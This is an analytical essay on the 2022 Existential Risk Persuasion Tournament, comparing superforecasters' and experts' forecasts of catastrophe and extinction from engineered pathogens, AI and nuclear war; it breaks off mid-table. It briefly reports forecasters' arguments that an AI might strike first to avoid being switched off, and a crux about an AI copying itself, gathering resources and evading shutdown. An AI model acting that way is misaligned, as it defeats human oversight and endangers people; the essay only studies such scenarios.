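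The difference in evidence can also distort a ranking. In *Are top existential risk estimates 50,000 times too high?*, the blogger titotal (2026), who stresses that he is no expert on existential risks, applies the optimiser's curse to them. When people rank causes by rough estimates, the causes at the top tend to be there partly because somebody overestimated them, and the effect is strongest for causes with the least evidence. Suppose that engineered pathogens and AI each have a true probability of 1%, and that estimates can be too high or too low by a factor of 3 for pathogens and 30 for AI. If the AI estimate is too high, it comes out at 30% and exceeds any estimate for pathogens. If it is too low, it comes out at 0.03% and funders ignore it. Whenever AI leads this ranking, its estimate is therefore 30 times too high. A reader who sees AI ranked first should discount the AI estimate more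 than the pathogen estimate, but how much more depends on the usual size of the errors, which nobody has been able to measure for either risk.

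## The 2022 forecasting tournament's figures for both risks

The XPT's organisers paid participants for good forecasts and made them defend their answers to one another. The questions about engineered pathogens and AI used the same end date and the same two levels of severity, so they were defined in more comparable terms than those in the Oxford poll, which compared the single biggest engineered pandemic with all deaths from AI. But the organisers did not give the two risks equal discussion. Participants spent months debating AI in writing and never formally discussed whether a pathogen could cause extinction.

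### Payments and stages

Nobody can score a forecast about 2100 until 2100, and if humanity died out, nobody would be left to reward for a correct forecast. A few months before the XPT began, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) warned in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that ordinary tournaments are poorly suited to existential risk, because feedback on accuracy comes slowly and good short-run proxies for long-run outcomes are hard to find. Ezra Karger and Philip Tetlock were also among the XPT's researchers.

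The organisers paid mostly for things they could check within a few years. Participants could win prizes for accurate forecasts about 2024 and 2030, and for written explanations that helped others forecast better. For later dates, the organisers used reciprocal scoring, in which each forecaster also predicts the other participants' answers and earns more the closer that prediction is. Someone who put extinction from AI at 5%, but expected the median superforecaster to say 0.5%, would submit both numbers and be scored on the second. The hope is that people who can predict the answers of other careful forecasters also tend to judge the question itself well.

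Reciprocal scoring may partly reward familiarity with other forecasters rather than accuracy. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the Forecasting Research Institute, reports that superforecasters scored higher than experts because they were better at predicting other superforecasters. The two groups were about equally good at predicting the experts. Superforecasters are a small community and have often discussed forecasts with one another, so they might predict each other well without being more accurate about the world.

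Clancy (2023) describes the tournament's four stages in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*. Participants first submitted forecasts alone. They then joined online teams of either all superforecasters or all experts, discussed the questions and could revise their answers. In the third stage, the organisers merged each team of superforecasters with a team of experts, who discussed the questions again and could revise their forecasts. Finally, everyone saw other teams' forecasts and arguments and could revise once more. Each team also kept a shared document with the strongest argument for its median forecast, the case for higher and lower forecasts, and the main points of disagreement. The published figures are medians of the individual forecasts from the last stage, except those for the pathogen questions that the organisers kept out of the debate.

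The organisers planned to pay each participant between $2,000 and $10,000, depending on effort and accuracy. Clancy says that participants typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament. That is far more time than a conference questionnaire takes, but participants had to divide it among 59 questions. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more worried about AI than most, thought this spread the debate too thinly. In an account quoted by Astral Codex Ten, he says he would have preferred to focus on a few central disagreements, such as how suddenly AI would go from human to superhuman ability.

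Other participants described similar problems in comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. One had spent about 90 minutes on a single early forecast about pandemics, and recalled that feedback usually took more than a week, by which time the details had faded from memory. Another doubted that written comment threads were adequate for such complicated subjects and had wanted to set up calls. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, the journal version of the results, that neither side had materially moved the other's views after four months of discussion.

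### The participants

The organisers recruited the 89 superforecasters through Good Judgment Inc., a forecasting company. These forecasters had either received the title in a 2015 study or done especially well in the company's later tournaments on short-run questions. The organisers found the 80 experts through advertisements and by contacting university departments, research laboratories and organisations that work on existential risk. About 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters had attended an effective altruism meetup, according to a commenter who quotes the full report. Many people in that movement already worried about both pathogens and AI, so recruiting experts this way probably raised their figures for both risks.

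The organisers classed 14 of the 80 as biorisk experts. Eight were graduate students. The others included policy researchers, medical doctors and a professor, and some had more than one role. Six specialised in health security, and only two worked in synthetic biology or bioengineering, the fields closest to making an engineered pathogen. When a reader asked how these experts compared with others in their profession, the organisers replied that the 14 were probably more concerned about catastrophe than, for example, attendees of the Global Health Security Conference.

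The group of AI experts was about twice as large, with 30 people answering the question on catastrophe. McCluskey did not notice anyone with substantial machine learning expertise among the participants he dealt with, though he saw only a small fraction of them. Experts in general were also much more likely than superforecasters to drop out. A commenter on the announcement puts the rates at 51% and 19%.

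### The medians for 2100

In the tournament, a catastrophe meant the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction meant a world population below 5,000. The five-year limit excludes some of the worst disasters in history. Astral Codex Ten points out that the Black Death and the Mongol conquests each killed about a fifth of humanity, but over decades.

| Cause | Catastrophe: superforecasters | Catastrophe: domain experts | Extinction: superforecasters | Extinction: domain experts |
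|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineered pathogens | 0.8% | 3% | 0.01% | 1% |
| Natural pathogens | 1% | 0.85% | 0.0018% | 0.01% |
| AI | 2.13% | 12% | 0.38% | 3% |
| Nuclear weapons | 4% | 8% | 0.074% | 0.55% |
| All causes | 9% | 20% | 1% | 6% |

The pathogen figures come from the organisers' post *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, the AI figures from Hadshar, the nuclear figures from a separate post by the Forecasting Research Institute, and the totals from its announcement.

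Both groups put AI above engineered pathogens at both levels of severity. Among the domain experts, however, biorisk specialists answered for pathogens, AI specialists for AI and nuclear specialists for nuclear weapons, so it's possible that no single expert held the ranking in the last column. The superforecasters' columns are easier to interpret because mostly the same people answered every question.

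The medians for the two risks come from slightly different groups. The AI medians include answers from 88 superforecasters in the last stage of the tournament. The engineered-pathogen medians come from a survey after the tournament, which 73 superforecasters completed, although a table in the same post gives 77. Hadshar recalculated the AI extinction medians for participants who answered the final survey, and got 0.225% instead of 0.38% for superforecasters and 2% instead of 3% for AI experts. These lower figures are a fairer comparison with the 0.01% and 1% for engineered pathogens, at least for the superforecasters, because their two groups of respondents largely overlap.

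The final survey also included forecasts conditional on artificial general intelligence (AGI) arriving by 2070. The organisers defined AGI as cheap systems that could fully replace human labour, or that would transform the world as profoundly. Under that condition, the superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI experts' rose from 2% to 6%. For "transformative" AI, defined by a 15% jump in world output within a year, the experts' median was 3%. The two definitions describe similar worlds, so the twofold difference in the experts' medians suggests that the medians of about 20 experts depend a good deal on wording.

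The superforecasters' median probabilities of extinction from the four named causes add up to about 0.47%, less than half of their 1% median for all causes. Medians don't have to add up, as the 2016 survey of AI researchers showed, but the gap is a reminder that the superforecasters' answers are imprecise for such small probabilities.

The format of the question can matter even more. The organisers also surveyed the public, and a commenter on the announcement cites a passage of the report in which people's estimates of extinction risk were a million times lower when they answered in odds ("1 in so many") instead of percentages. An employee of the institute, speaking personally, expected a smaller effect on the experts, who mostly had settled views, and on superforecasters, who are used to probabilities. That seems likely, but even a much smaller effect would matter here, because the experts'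 and superforecasters' medians for extinction by an engineered pathogen differ by a factor of a hundred.

### Pathogen extinction without a debate

The teams debated AI catastrophe and extinction in the second and third stages and recorded their reasons. In Hadshar's summary, the sceptics argued that progress in AI might stall, that people would defend themselves, and that an AI system would have little reason to devote the considerable resources needed to kill millions of people in remote places. Those who gave higher figures replied that a system might improve itself until it had new means of attack (some named bioweapons), or strike first to prevent anyone from switching it off.

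There is no such record for pathogens because the organisers' funders worried about information hazards, which are facts or ideas that could help somebody do harm. If 169 participants spent four months working out how a pathogen might cause human extinction, their notes could help a terrorist. The organisers therefore left catastrophe and extinction from pathogens out of the main tournament and asked about them only in surveys before and after it, in which participants gave no written reasons.

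This was probably a sensible precaution, but it makes the 0.01% and the 1% much closer to poll answers than to debated forecasts. Clancy calls the XPT's forecasts the gold standard for biological catastrophes because they came from many people with a record of accuracy, access to expertise and incentives to do well. He cautions that this doesn't make them correct. Even the case for calling them the best available is weaker for pathogen extinction, because superforecasters and biorisk experts never formally discussed it with each other.

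The lack of debate about engineered pathogens might have affected the forecasts less than one would expect, since months of argument about AI changed few minds. The main drawback is that nobody can inspect the reasons for the 1% for engineered pathogens, whereas readers can find and judge the arguments about the 3% for extinction from AI in the team documents.

#### Seven answers

All 14 biorisk experts completed the first survey, but only seven completed the second, so the published 1% is the fourth-highest of seven answers. If these seven were a random sample of a larger profession, each would have an even chance of falling above or below the profession's true median, and the chance that all seven fell on the same side would be 2 × (1/2)^7, or about 1.6%. The range from the lowest answer to the highest would therefore contain the true median about 98% of the time. Without the lowest and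 highest answers, that falls to 87.5%. With so few people, the margin of error has to cover almost the whole spread of their answers. The seven were also not a random sample, because of how the organisers recruited them and because half of the original group had left.

Between the two surveys, the superforecasters' median for extinction by an engineered pathogen fell by about an order of magnitude, while the experts' rose slightly. Dropouts did not cause these changes, which also appear among participants who completed both surveys. The superforecasters may have applied reasoning from related topics. Teams that discussed nuclear war noted how hard it would be to kill people in the Arctic or on isolated Pacific islands, which is also true of a pandemic. Months of practice with very small probabilities may also have influenced their estimates. Without written reasons, both explanations are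 guesses.

The superforecasters' 0.01% lies between Millett and Snyder-Beattie's estimates for war (0.005%) and terrorism (0.014%), while the experts' 1% is half the Oxford participants' 2%. The superforecasters may be close to Millett and Snyder-Beattie because they usually start from records of past events, as those two did. The experts, like Ord, may have given more weight to technology that doesn't exist yet. If so, the two groups' forecasts differed for the same reason as the earlier estimates, and the tournament did not settle that disagreement.

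### The debated question on pandemics

The organisers let the teams discuss a milder pandemic, in which a single pathogen kills more than 1% of the people alive at the start of a five-year period. One percent of today's population is about 80 million people. By most estimates, the 1918 influenza would have met this threshold. Participants forecast engineered and natural pathogens separately for three dates, and Clancy gives the medians from the final stage.

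| Pathogen kills more than 1% of people | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineered: superforecasters | 0.25% | 1.5% | 4% |
| Engineered: biorisk experts | 1.22% | 8% | 10.25% |
| Natural: superforecasters | 0.5% | 1.69% | 3.62% |
| Natural: biorisk experts | 1% | 5% | 8.14% |

The experts' figure for engineered pathogens by 2100 is about two and a half times the superforecasters'. The ratio rises to nearly four for the death of a tenth of humanity and to a hundred for extinction. The two groups disagreed only moderately about whether an engineered pathogen would cause a very large pandemic. Most of their disagreement was about whether such a pandemic could kill nearly everyone, which they never discussed.

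Clancy converted the medians into annual rates. For the biorisk experts, the yearly chance of such an engineered pandemic is 0.18% up to 2030, 0.35% from 2030 to 2050, and 0.05% after that. The superforecasters' rate hardly changes, at 0.04%, 0.06% and 0.05%. The experts' rate may fall sevenfold after 2050 because they expected defences to catch up. Ord, by contrast, expects the danger to keep growing as more people learn the techniques. Clancy considers the pattern weak evidence, since most of the changes are small compared with the uncertainty in the medians. It could also come from forecasters paying less attention to the later date. An expert who had already given 8% for 2050 might have added a couple of points for 2100 without calculating the annual rate that implied.

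#### Arguments about natural pandemics

For natural pathogens, the teams started from history, though they disagreed about which centuries to count and how far to trust old death tolls. Most put the yearly chance of a pandemic on this scale between 0.1% and 0.5%, most often at 0.3% to 0.35%. Over the 78 years to 2100, a yearly chance of 0.3% to 0.35% gives a probability of about 21% to 24%. The final medians of 3.62% and 8.14% are far lower, so most forecasters must have thought the risk had fallen a great deal.

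Their main reason was better medicine and public health, including antibiotics, disease surveillance and rapid vaccine development. One team also argued that many of the worst historical epidemics happened when an existing disease reached people who had never been exposed to it, as smallpox did in the Americas. Travel has since mixed the world's diseases so thoroughly, the team argued, that a comparable death toll would require a pathogen new to everyone. Against this, teams noted that travel also spreads new diseases faster, that climate change and changes in land use may help new diseases emerge, and that ageing populations are more vulnerable.

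These are reasonable grounds for going below the historical rate, but the forecasters often listed them without saying how much each should count. The superforecasters put the risk at about a sixth of the historical rate, and the experts put it at somewhat more than a third. The summary of their arguments doesn't explain why the superforecasters' reduction should be so much larger.

#### Arguments about engineered and released pathogens

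The historical record is less useful for forecasting deliberate attacks and laboratory escapes, and the teams disagreed about what to count. They could count only successful attacks, or also include attempts and cases where somebody would have attacked if they had had a suitable weapon. Laboratory accidents pose the same problem, because some are only suspected escapes and others were near misses. Most forecasters counted only events that would have met the terms of the question, which gives a historical rate of zero for most of the bioweapon questions. The exception was attacks by states that kill at least 1,000 people, where forecasters usually cited Japan's use of biological weapons in China during the Second World War. Some also counted the colonial use of smallpox against Indigenous peoples, or the siege of Caffa in 1346, which by some accounts brought the plague to Europe.

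The case for higher figures rested on technology. Most teams expected pathogens to become easier to make or alter, so more people could do it, and several forecasters thought attack would be easier than defence. But forecasters disagreed about how hard it is to make a pathogen both deadly and contagious enough to kill 80 million people, and about how likely anyone would be to use one successfully if it existed. These two questions are close to the second and third steps in Fodor's chain, to which he gave probabilities of 10% and 20%.

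The case for lower figures was mainly about motive. Forecasters observed that a contagious weapon is hard to aim and costs a lot to develop, and that there is no good historical example of one that worked. An army or a terrorist group can instead aim bullets, poisons and bombs at its enemy. Others replied that a state without nuclear weapons might want a biological deterrent, that some groups might wish to kill everybody, and that future technology could remove some of the present drawbacks. Fodor's objection to Ord, that a secret pathogen deters nobody, also applies to the reply about deterrence.

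The argument from motive is more convincing for states than for the very few people who would see indiscriminate killing as an advantage. It is a reason to think an attack is less likely in general, but it gives little reason to think an attack by one of those people would be less likely to be catastrophic, and such attacks matter most for extinction.

### Experts who expected no large attacks

The organisers also asked about specific ways a biological disaster could begin. Two questions concerned how many biological weapons attacks would kill at least 1,000 people by 2050, and two more used a threshold of 100,000 deaths.

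| Expected number by 2050 | Superforecasters | Biorisk experts |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory escapes that kill at least 1,000 | 0.68 | 0.5 |
| Attacks by states that kill at least 1,000 | 1 | 1.4 |
| Attacks by others that kill at least 1,000 | 1 | 2 |
| Attacks by states that kill at least 100,000 | 0.15 | 0 |
| Attacks by others that kill at least 100,000 | 0.038 | 0 |

The laboratory figures are fractions partly because the origin of an outbreak may remain uncertain. If a panel of specialists later judged an outbreak 30% likely to have come from a laboratory, that outbreak would count as 0.3 of an escape.

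The experts' zeros are hard to reconcile with their other answers. Their median forecast was an 8% chance that an engineered pathogen would kill more than 80 million people by 2050. If all of that risk came from deliberate attacks, the expected number of attacks with at least 100,000 deaths would be 0.08 or more. The experts also expected more of the smaller attacks than the superforecasters did (3.4 against 2 in total) and thought more countries would appear to have biological weapons programmes by 2050 (10.5 against 7). Given those answers, one might expect them to forecast more large attacks too.

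Past attacks offer a rough check on whether each group's forecasts are consistent. With the exponent of 0.5 that Millett and Snyder-Beattie used for terrorism, an attack that kills 100,000 people is ten times rarer than one that kills 1,000. The superforecasters' forecast of two smaller attacks would then imply 0.2 larger ones, close to the 0.188 that their medians add up to. The experts' forecast of 3.4 smaller attacks would imply 0.34 larger ones, but they forecast zero. The superforecasters' answers therefore fit together and the experts' don't, although the superforecasters' match is this close partly by luck, since the exponent is so uncertain.

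The simplest explanation is that many experts gave the number of large attacks they thought most likely instead of an average over all possibilities. Somebody who sees a 90% chance of no such attack and a 10% chance of one would give zero as the most likely number and 0.1 as the average. If at least half of the experts gave the most likely number, the median would be zero however worried they were. Participants could also skip 11 of the 14 biorisk questions, and the organisers say that only a few experts answered some of them. The zeros may therefore not come from the same people as the 8%.

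Part of the 8% could also come from accidents. The experts expected 0.5 laboratory escapes with at least 1,000 deaths by 2050, and an engineered virus that escaped could in principle kill far more. It would be surprising if accidents made up most of the risk, though, because the superforecasters expected slightly more escapes and still gave a much lower chance of a very large pandemic.

The organisers suggest that one or both groups may not have connected their overall estimates with their estimates for particular routes. They also suggest that experts may have had other routes in mind, such as an AI system releasing a pathogen on its own initiative, which might not count as an attack by a state or a "non-state actor". In that case, some of the experts' engineered-pandemic risk would also be AI risk. Any of these explanations would make the experts' pathogen medians harder to use, because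 it would be unclear what the experts expected to go wrong.

### Where pathogens rank

The tournament's organisers write in their biorisk post that every group, including the domain experts, considered biorisk less likely than AI or nuclear weapons to cause either a catastrophe or human extinction. Their published medians support most of this claim but contradict one part.

The claim holds for catastrophe. The domain experts gave 3% for engineered pathogens and 0.85% for natural ones, which together are well below the 8% for nuclear weapons. It also holds for the superforecasters' extinction forecasts, which were about 0.012% for all pathogens and 0.074% for nuclear weapons. But the biorisk experts' median for extinction by an engineered pathogen was 1%, almost twice the nuclear experts' 0.55% for nuclear weapons. The domain experts therefore ranked engineered pathogens second as an extinction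 risk, behind AI and ahead of nuclear weapons.

The organisers don't explain this in either post. They illustrate the claim with figures for all the experts pooled, and it may well be true of those. The median nuclear extinction forecasts were 0.19% for experts in other fields and 0.7% for generalists in existential risk, so the pooled median must lie between the two. For pathogens to rank lower, the pooled experts must have put them below 0.7%, which is quite possible if people outside biology worried less about them than the seven specialists did. The claim would then be wrong only when applied to the domain specialists' forecasts of extinction.

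For those specialists, the published medians are a better guide than the sentence about them, though not a firm one. The 1% median comes from seven biorisk experts and the 0.55% median from 13 other specialists, and each group was judging the danger it had chosen to study. If two of the seven had given much lower answers, the order could have reversed. More than 70 superforecasters, as a group, put nuclear weapons above engineered pathogens, and that ranking is less likely to depend on who happened to reply. It conflicts with Ord's view that engineered pandemics were more than 30 times as likely as nuclear war to cause an existential catastrophe.

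In surveys before and after the tournament, participants also divided three resources among the risks: an extra $10,000, the time of 100 new researchers, and $50 billion in an imaginary world where nobody was yet spending anything on preventing catastrophes. Hadshar reports that both groups gave AI the largest share on every question in both surveys, except that the superforecasters gave the most to nuclear risk and the second most to AI when they divided the $50 billion after the tournament. They may have thought that AI was more neglected in 2022 even though nuclear risk deserved more money overall.

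## Why superforecasters and experts disagreed, and how their forecasts have fared

By the end of the tournament, the biorisk experts' median probability of extinction by an engineered pathogen was a hundred times the superforecasters', and the AI experts' median probability of extinction by AI was about eight times the superforecasters'. Organisers, participants and outside readers have proposed several explanations, most of them about AI, where the two groups were furthest apart in percentage points. Some of these explanations can also be checked against the pathogen figures.

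### Who signed up and who stayed

The experts' closer ties to effective altruism could explain much of the gap. Of the 80 experts, 42% (about 34) had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. If all 34 gave higher answers than the other 46, the median for all 80 would be about the sixth-highest answer among those 46, whose own median could be far lower.

However, people with no tie to the movement also give high figures for AI. In 2023, AI Impacts surveyed researchers it had found through publication lists, and their median was 5% for an outcome somewhat broader than extinction. In an online survey by the tournament's organisers, college graduates put the chance of extinction from AI at 2%, close to the AI experts' 3%.

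The nuclear experts don't fit the explanation well either. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement of the results was surprised that the experts' 0.55% for extinction was so high, since effective altruists usually give low figures for nuclear war. Ord put the risk at 0.1%, even though his estimate covered a broader outcome and a longer period. If the experts had simply taken their views from the movement, their nuclear figure should have been lower. For engineered pathogens there is no outside survey to compare with, so selection could still account for much of the 1%.

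The superforecasters were self-selected too. In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), an interview for 80,000 Hours, Karger recalls that three superforecasters declined to take part because they thought the experts were wrong about these dangers and didn't expect to enjoy the work. Those who accepted may therefore worry more than superforecasters in general. He also suggests that the most worried experts may have stayed away because they would rather spend 50 hours reducing a risk than forecasting it. If he is right about both groups, the gap between superforecasters and experts at large is wider than the published one. He is less concerned about bias among the experts because their figures resemble those from earlier expert surveys. This is only limited reassurance, because some of those surveys, such as the 2008 Oxford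 poll, also relied on people who had chosen to attend.

Experts also dropped out much more often than superforecasters (51% against 19%). One commenter on the announcement suspected that the experts who joined such an odd project and stayed were unusually open to unorthodox beliefs, such as that AI might kill everyone. But drop-out can't have created the gap on AI, which was already there in the first private forecasts. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that the AI experts began at 6% for extinction by 2100 and the superforecasters at 0.5%. The experts who stayed longest also weren't more worried than the rest. The AI experts who answered the final survey had a median of 2%, against 3% for everyone in the last stage of the tournament.

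The gap between superforecasters' and experts' estimates of the risk of extinction by an engineered pathogen grew from just under tenfold in the first survey to a hundredfold in the last, mainly because the superforecasters lowered their estimates. Any explanation of the published gap must therefore cover both why the groups disagreed at the start and why the superforecasters then lowered their estimates on a question nobody was debating.

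### Temperament and starting points

The Forecasting Research Institute reported in its announcement that participants who gave high figures for AI also tended to give high figures for biorisk and nuclear weapons. The three dangers have little in common technically, so the correlation probably comes partly from the forecasters themselves. Karger suggests in the interview by Rodriguez and Harris that people differ in how fragile they think the world is and in whether they expect regulators to respond well. Someone who expects governments to mishandle a new pandemic would presumably expect them to mishandle a dangerous AI system too.

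The correlation could also come from how people express small probabilities. Someone who writes 1% for anything very unlikely will look more worried about every danger than someone who is comfortable writing 0.01%, even if the two feel the same. This can't fully explain the pathogen forecasts, because the biorisk experts were willing to use very small numbers. Their median for extinction by a natural pathogen was 0.01%, a hundred times lower than for an engineered one.

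The experts and superforecasters disagreed more about dangers with less history to go on, whereas a difference in temperament or habits with numbers alone should have produced a gap of about the same size for every danger. For the death of a tenth of humanity, the experts' median forecast was slightly below the superforecasters' for natural pathogens, twice as high for nuclear weapons, nearly four times as high for engineered pathogens and nearly six times as high for AI. People have centuries of records on natural epidemics, a few decades of near misses with nuclear weapons, a handful of biological attacks, and almost nothing comparable for AI.

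Superforecasters may start from how often something has happened, and experts from what a new technology might make possible, which would explain this pattern. Where a long record exists, both groups would use it and reach similar answers. Where none exists, only the superforecasters would treat the absence of past disasters as a reason for a very low number. The pattern could be partly accidental, because each row of the comparison involves a different set of experts, but it fits the arguments that participants made.

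Karger followed the debates as they happened and described one kind of exchange to Rodriguez and Harris. An expert would say that a forecast came from Ord's book, a superforecaster would reply that this was one philosopher's opinion and not evidence, and the discussion would stall. The superforecaster's objection was a good one, because Ord's 1 in 30 rests on no calculation that anyone else can check. But a history without engineered pandemics doesn't establish a 0.01% risk of extinction either. If the technology that creates the danger is only now arriving, that history is just as consistent with a risk of 0.1% or 1%.

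Karger thinks superforecasters' record of accuracy on short-term geopolitical questions is a reason to trust them if the future resembles the past. But if technology is changing quickly, he thinks people working at its frontier may know more. He warns against assuming that the truth lies between the two groups' medians, because both could be too high or both too low.

### Would better debate have closed the gap?

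Participants' complaints about slow feedback and too many questions suggest that the debate was less substantial than the organisers had hoped. In a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement, one participant wrote that he never really connected with his team of about a dozen mostly anonymous usernames, and that the work gradually wore down his motivation. He would have preferred teams of three to five. Another thought that team identities had made both sides stubborn.

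The teams also met only online, nobody had to spend a set number of hours on a disagreement, and no moderator helped two people identify exactly where they disagreed. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that persuasion was "largely a wash". On extinction from AI, the difference between the experts' and superforecasters' median forecasts fell from 5.5 to 2.6 percentage points because the experts lowered theirs. The ratio fell less, from twelvefold to eightfold. Karger isn't sure that persuasion caused even this change, since events in the news may have reassured some experts.

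The Forecasting Research Institute later brought together 22 people who disagreed sharply about AI for a more intensive debate about the reasons. It reports that the concerned participants, all domain experts, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, while the sceptics, mainly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. Participants spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the project. By the end, in Karger's judgement, they understood one another's arguments, but they had barely converged.

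This is fairly good evidence that shallow debate was not the main cause of the gap between superforecasters and experts in the XPT. It isn't conclusive, because the institute chose people who already disagreed, and they may be harder to persuade than average.

The 22 participants also looked for cruxes, meaning questions whose answers, known by 2030, would change their minds about the longer term. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that the two sides began about 25 percentage points apart, and that the best single crux could be expected to narrow the gap by only about one point. One crux was whether an independent evaluator would conclude that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. The sceptics said such a finding would raise their estimate from 0.1% to 1%, but they gave it only about a 1% chance.

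Both sides expected AI systems to outperform people in at least 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, the sceptics with 90% confidence and the concerned group with 88%. They also disagreed much less about the risk over the next thousand years than about the risk this century. Over the longer period, the concerned group gave a 40% chance, and the sceptics 30%, to a set of very bad outcomes from AI, including extinction and the loss of at least half the population together with a large fall in wellbeing. The sceptics had given a 0.12% chance to a narrower outcome by 2100, but the broader definition alone is unlikely to explain the rise to 30%. Much of their low figure for this century therefore seems to reflect a belief that the danger will come later. Whether superforecasters think the same about engineered pathogens is unknown, because nobody has reported a similar exercise for pathogens.

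Karger and colleagues offer a less flattering explanation for the stubbornness in the journal version of the XPT's results. They suggest that participants may have looked for evidence that confirmed what they already thought, instead of methodically weighing weak evidence about the distant future, and done so more freely on questions where they would never be proved wrong. In support, they report that the people most worried about AI made especially extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run. This evidence is inconclusive, because someone who honestly expects AI to become dangerous only after 2040 would make the same forecasts.

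### Predicting other people's forecasts

The same people also overestimated how worried the other participants were. This lowered their scores for "intersubjective accuracy", which measures how well a person predicts what others will forecast. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock had argued before the tournament that organisers should use such measures alongside ordinary accuracy, and the XPT paid participants for this kind of accuracy through reciprocal scoring. Participants with high intersubjective accuracy gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction from every source.

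Forecasters who saw less danger may have been better at predicting others' answers without being more perceptive. People often assume that others think roughly as they do, and this assumption is correct for anyone whose own view is near the median. If the median for extinction from AI is 0.4%, a forecaster who believes 0.5% will score well by guessing that everyone else says about 0.5%. A forecaster who believes 20% might make a large allowance for disagreement, guess 5%, and still be too high by a factor of more than twelve.

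The first forecaster would win by the same margin if the true risk were 20%, because the score depends on what the group believes. If nearly everyone in the group expected disaster, the pessimists would have the higher intersubjective accuracy. The result therefore mainly shows that high estimates were unusual in this tournament and that the people who gave them underestimated how unusual they were.

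Intersubjective accuracy could still be a sign of good judgement if people who score well on it also predict events accurately. The organisers intended to test it as an early indicator of reliable long-range forecasting. The first results, from questions that had answers by 2025, offer little support for using it to choose between high and low estimates. Participants who had been more accurate about real events were no more likely to give low estimates of the long-run risks than those who had been less accurate.

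### Percentages and odds

The organisers' survey of the public raises a more basic doubt about whether answers to questions about very small probabilities mean much. The organisers asked 912 college graduates the same questions as the tournament's participants, and the median answers were 5% for human extinction by 2100 from any cause and 2% for extinction caused by AI.

The organisers then asked the same pool of people a different form of the question. They first showed ten events with known probabilities, including a coin landing on tails (1 in 2), being killed by lightning in one's lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a newborn baby growing up to be US president (1 in 10 million). Respondents then filled in the X in "1 in X" for each danger.

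| Extinction by 2100 | Answer in percent | Answer in odds, with examples | How many times lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any cause | 5% | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

Both medians fell by nearly six orders of magnitude. The answer format and the list of examples had both changed, so the comparison can't show how much each contributed. People usually see percentages between 1 and 99, and may write 1% or 2% when they mean "very unlikely". They usually see odds used for lotteries and freak accidents, where 1 in a million is normal. The examples alone could also have lowered the answers. In a further survey the organisers removed the rarest examples, and Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that several respondents chose the lowest probability on whatever list they were given. They may have had no particular number in mind and only meant that the risk was tiny.

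The low answers are not obviously better than the high ones. One in 15 million is less than a tenth of the risk that Ord assigned to asteroids and comets alone, even after allowing for his slightly longer period, and that risk is one of the better measured. It is hard to believe that nuclear war, pandemics, AI and everything else together pose less risk than asteroids and comets.

Karger gives an example that needed the opposite correction. He asked Luisa Rodriguez for the chance that an American dies of a bee or wasp sting, and she guessed less than one in a million. After he told her the figure for lightning, she changed her answer to 1 in 70,000. The true figure is about 1 in 50,000. Some people's percentages are also a poor guide to how worried they are. Karger recalls a journalist asking Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, how likely AI was to cause human extinction.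 She said that she had to be an optimist, and gave about 15%.

The format of a question may affect how people rank dangers less than it affects the probabilities they give. The median estimate of extinction risk from AI was two-fifths of the median for total extinction risk when people answered in percentages, and half when they answered in odds, even though the odds format shrank both medians by a factor of more than half a million. Ratios of medians are an imperfect measure of relative risk. It would be useful to know whether the ratio between AI and engineered-pathogen estimates is similarly stable.

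#### Whether specialists are immune

Nobody has published the same experiment with superforecasters or domain experts. The institute's employee predicted a smaller effect on them, and a commenter replied that it could still be enormous. If switching to odds lowered the superforecasters' answers by a factor of 1,000 and the experts' by a factor of 10,000, both groups would be less affected than the public, but every published figure would be far too high or would depend far too much on the answer format.

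If those hypothetical reductions applied to the AI forecasts, the superforecasters' 0.38% would become about 1 in 260,000 and the experts' 3% about 1 in 330,000. The disagreement that survived four months of debate would almost disappear. There is no evidence that the effect is this large, but nobody can conclude much from the size of the gap until someone runs the test.

Another commenter thought the list of rare events mattered more than the odds format. To test this, the commenter proposed showing one group the rare events as percentages (0.0003% for lightning) and another group odds with mostly common examples, such as a die landing on five. The commenter also offered a small bet on the result.

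*Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)* listed better ways of eliciting low-probability forecasts among the institute's five topics for future research. By 2024 Pavel Atanasov was leading an experiment on the subject, using questions about rare events with known frequencies so that the researchers could score the answers. Karger said some methods had produced more accurate answers than others, but he didn't know whether the result would hold because only a few hundred people had taken part so far. In 2025 the institute still described its methods for low-probability forecasts as future work.

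Karger advises trying both groups' figures in any calculation that needs one. If the conclusion is the same with 0.3% and 3%, the disagreement doesn't matter for that decision. Clancy used the XPT's biological forecasts to ask whether faster science does more good than harm, and found that his answer depended heavily on which group's forecasts he used. The answer scale makes calculations like his more uncertain, because the two medians may not span the range of reasonable figures.

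### The forecasts that have come due

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025) compares the forecasts with what happened on the 38 questions that had answers by mid-2025. The institute counts 172 questions in all, presumably because it treats different dates for the same event separately. Superforecasters and experts answering within their own field were almost equally accurate. The best and worst groups in the tournament differed by 0.18 standard deviations, which is small enough to be due to chance.

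Both groups did far better than the educated members of the public, whose score was 1.82 standard deviations below that of the median participant. But individual participants did not beat two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (2025) explains that these rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events, which did not happen, or about quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of many forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. Weak evidence suggests that these medians beat the no-change rule, but they did not beat the trend rule.

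The largest surprises were in AI. The table gives the probability each group had assigned to the results AI systems achieved. MATH consists of competition mathematics problems, MMLU of exam questions in many subjects, and QuALITY of questions about long texts.

| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
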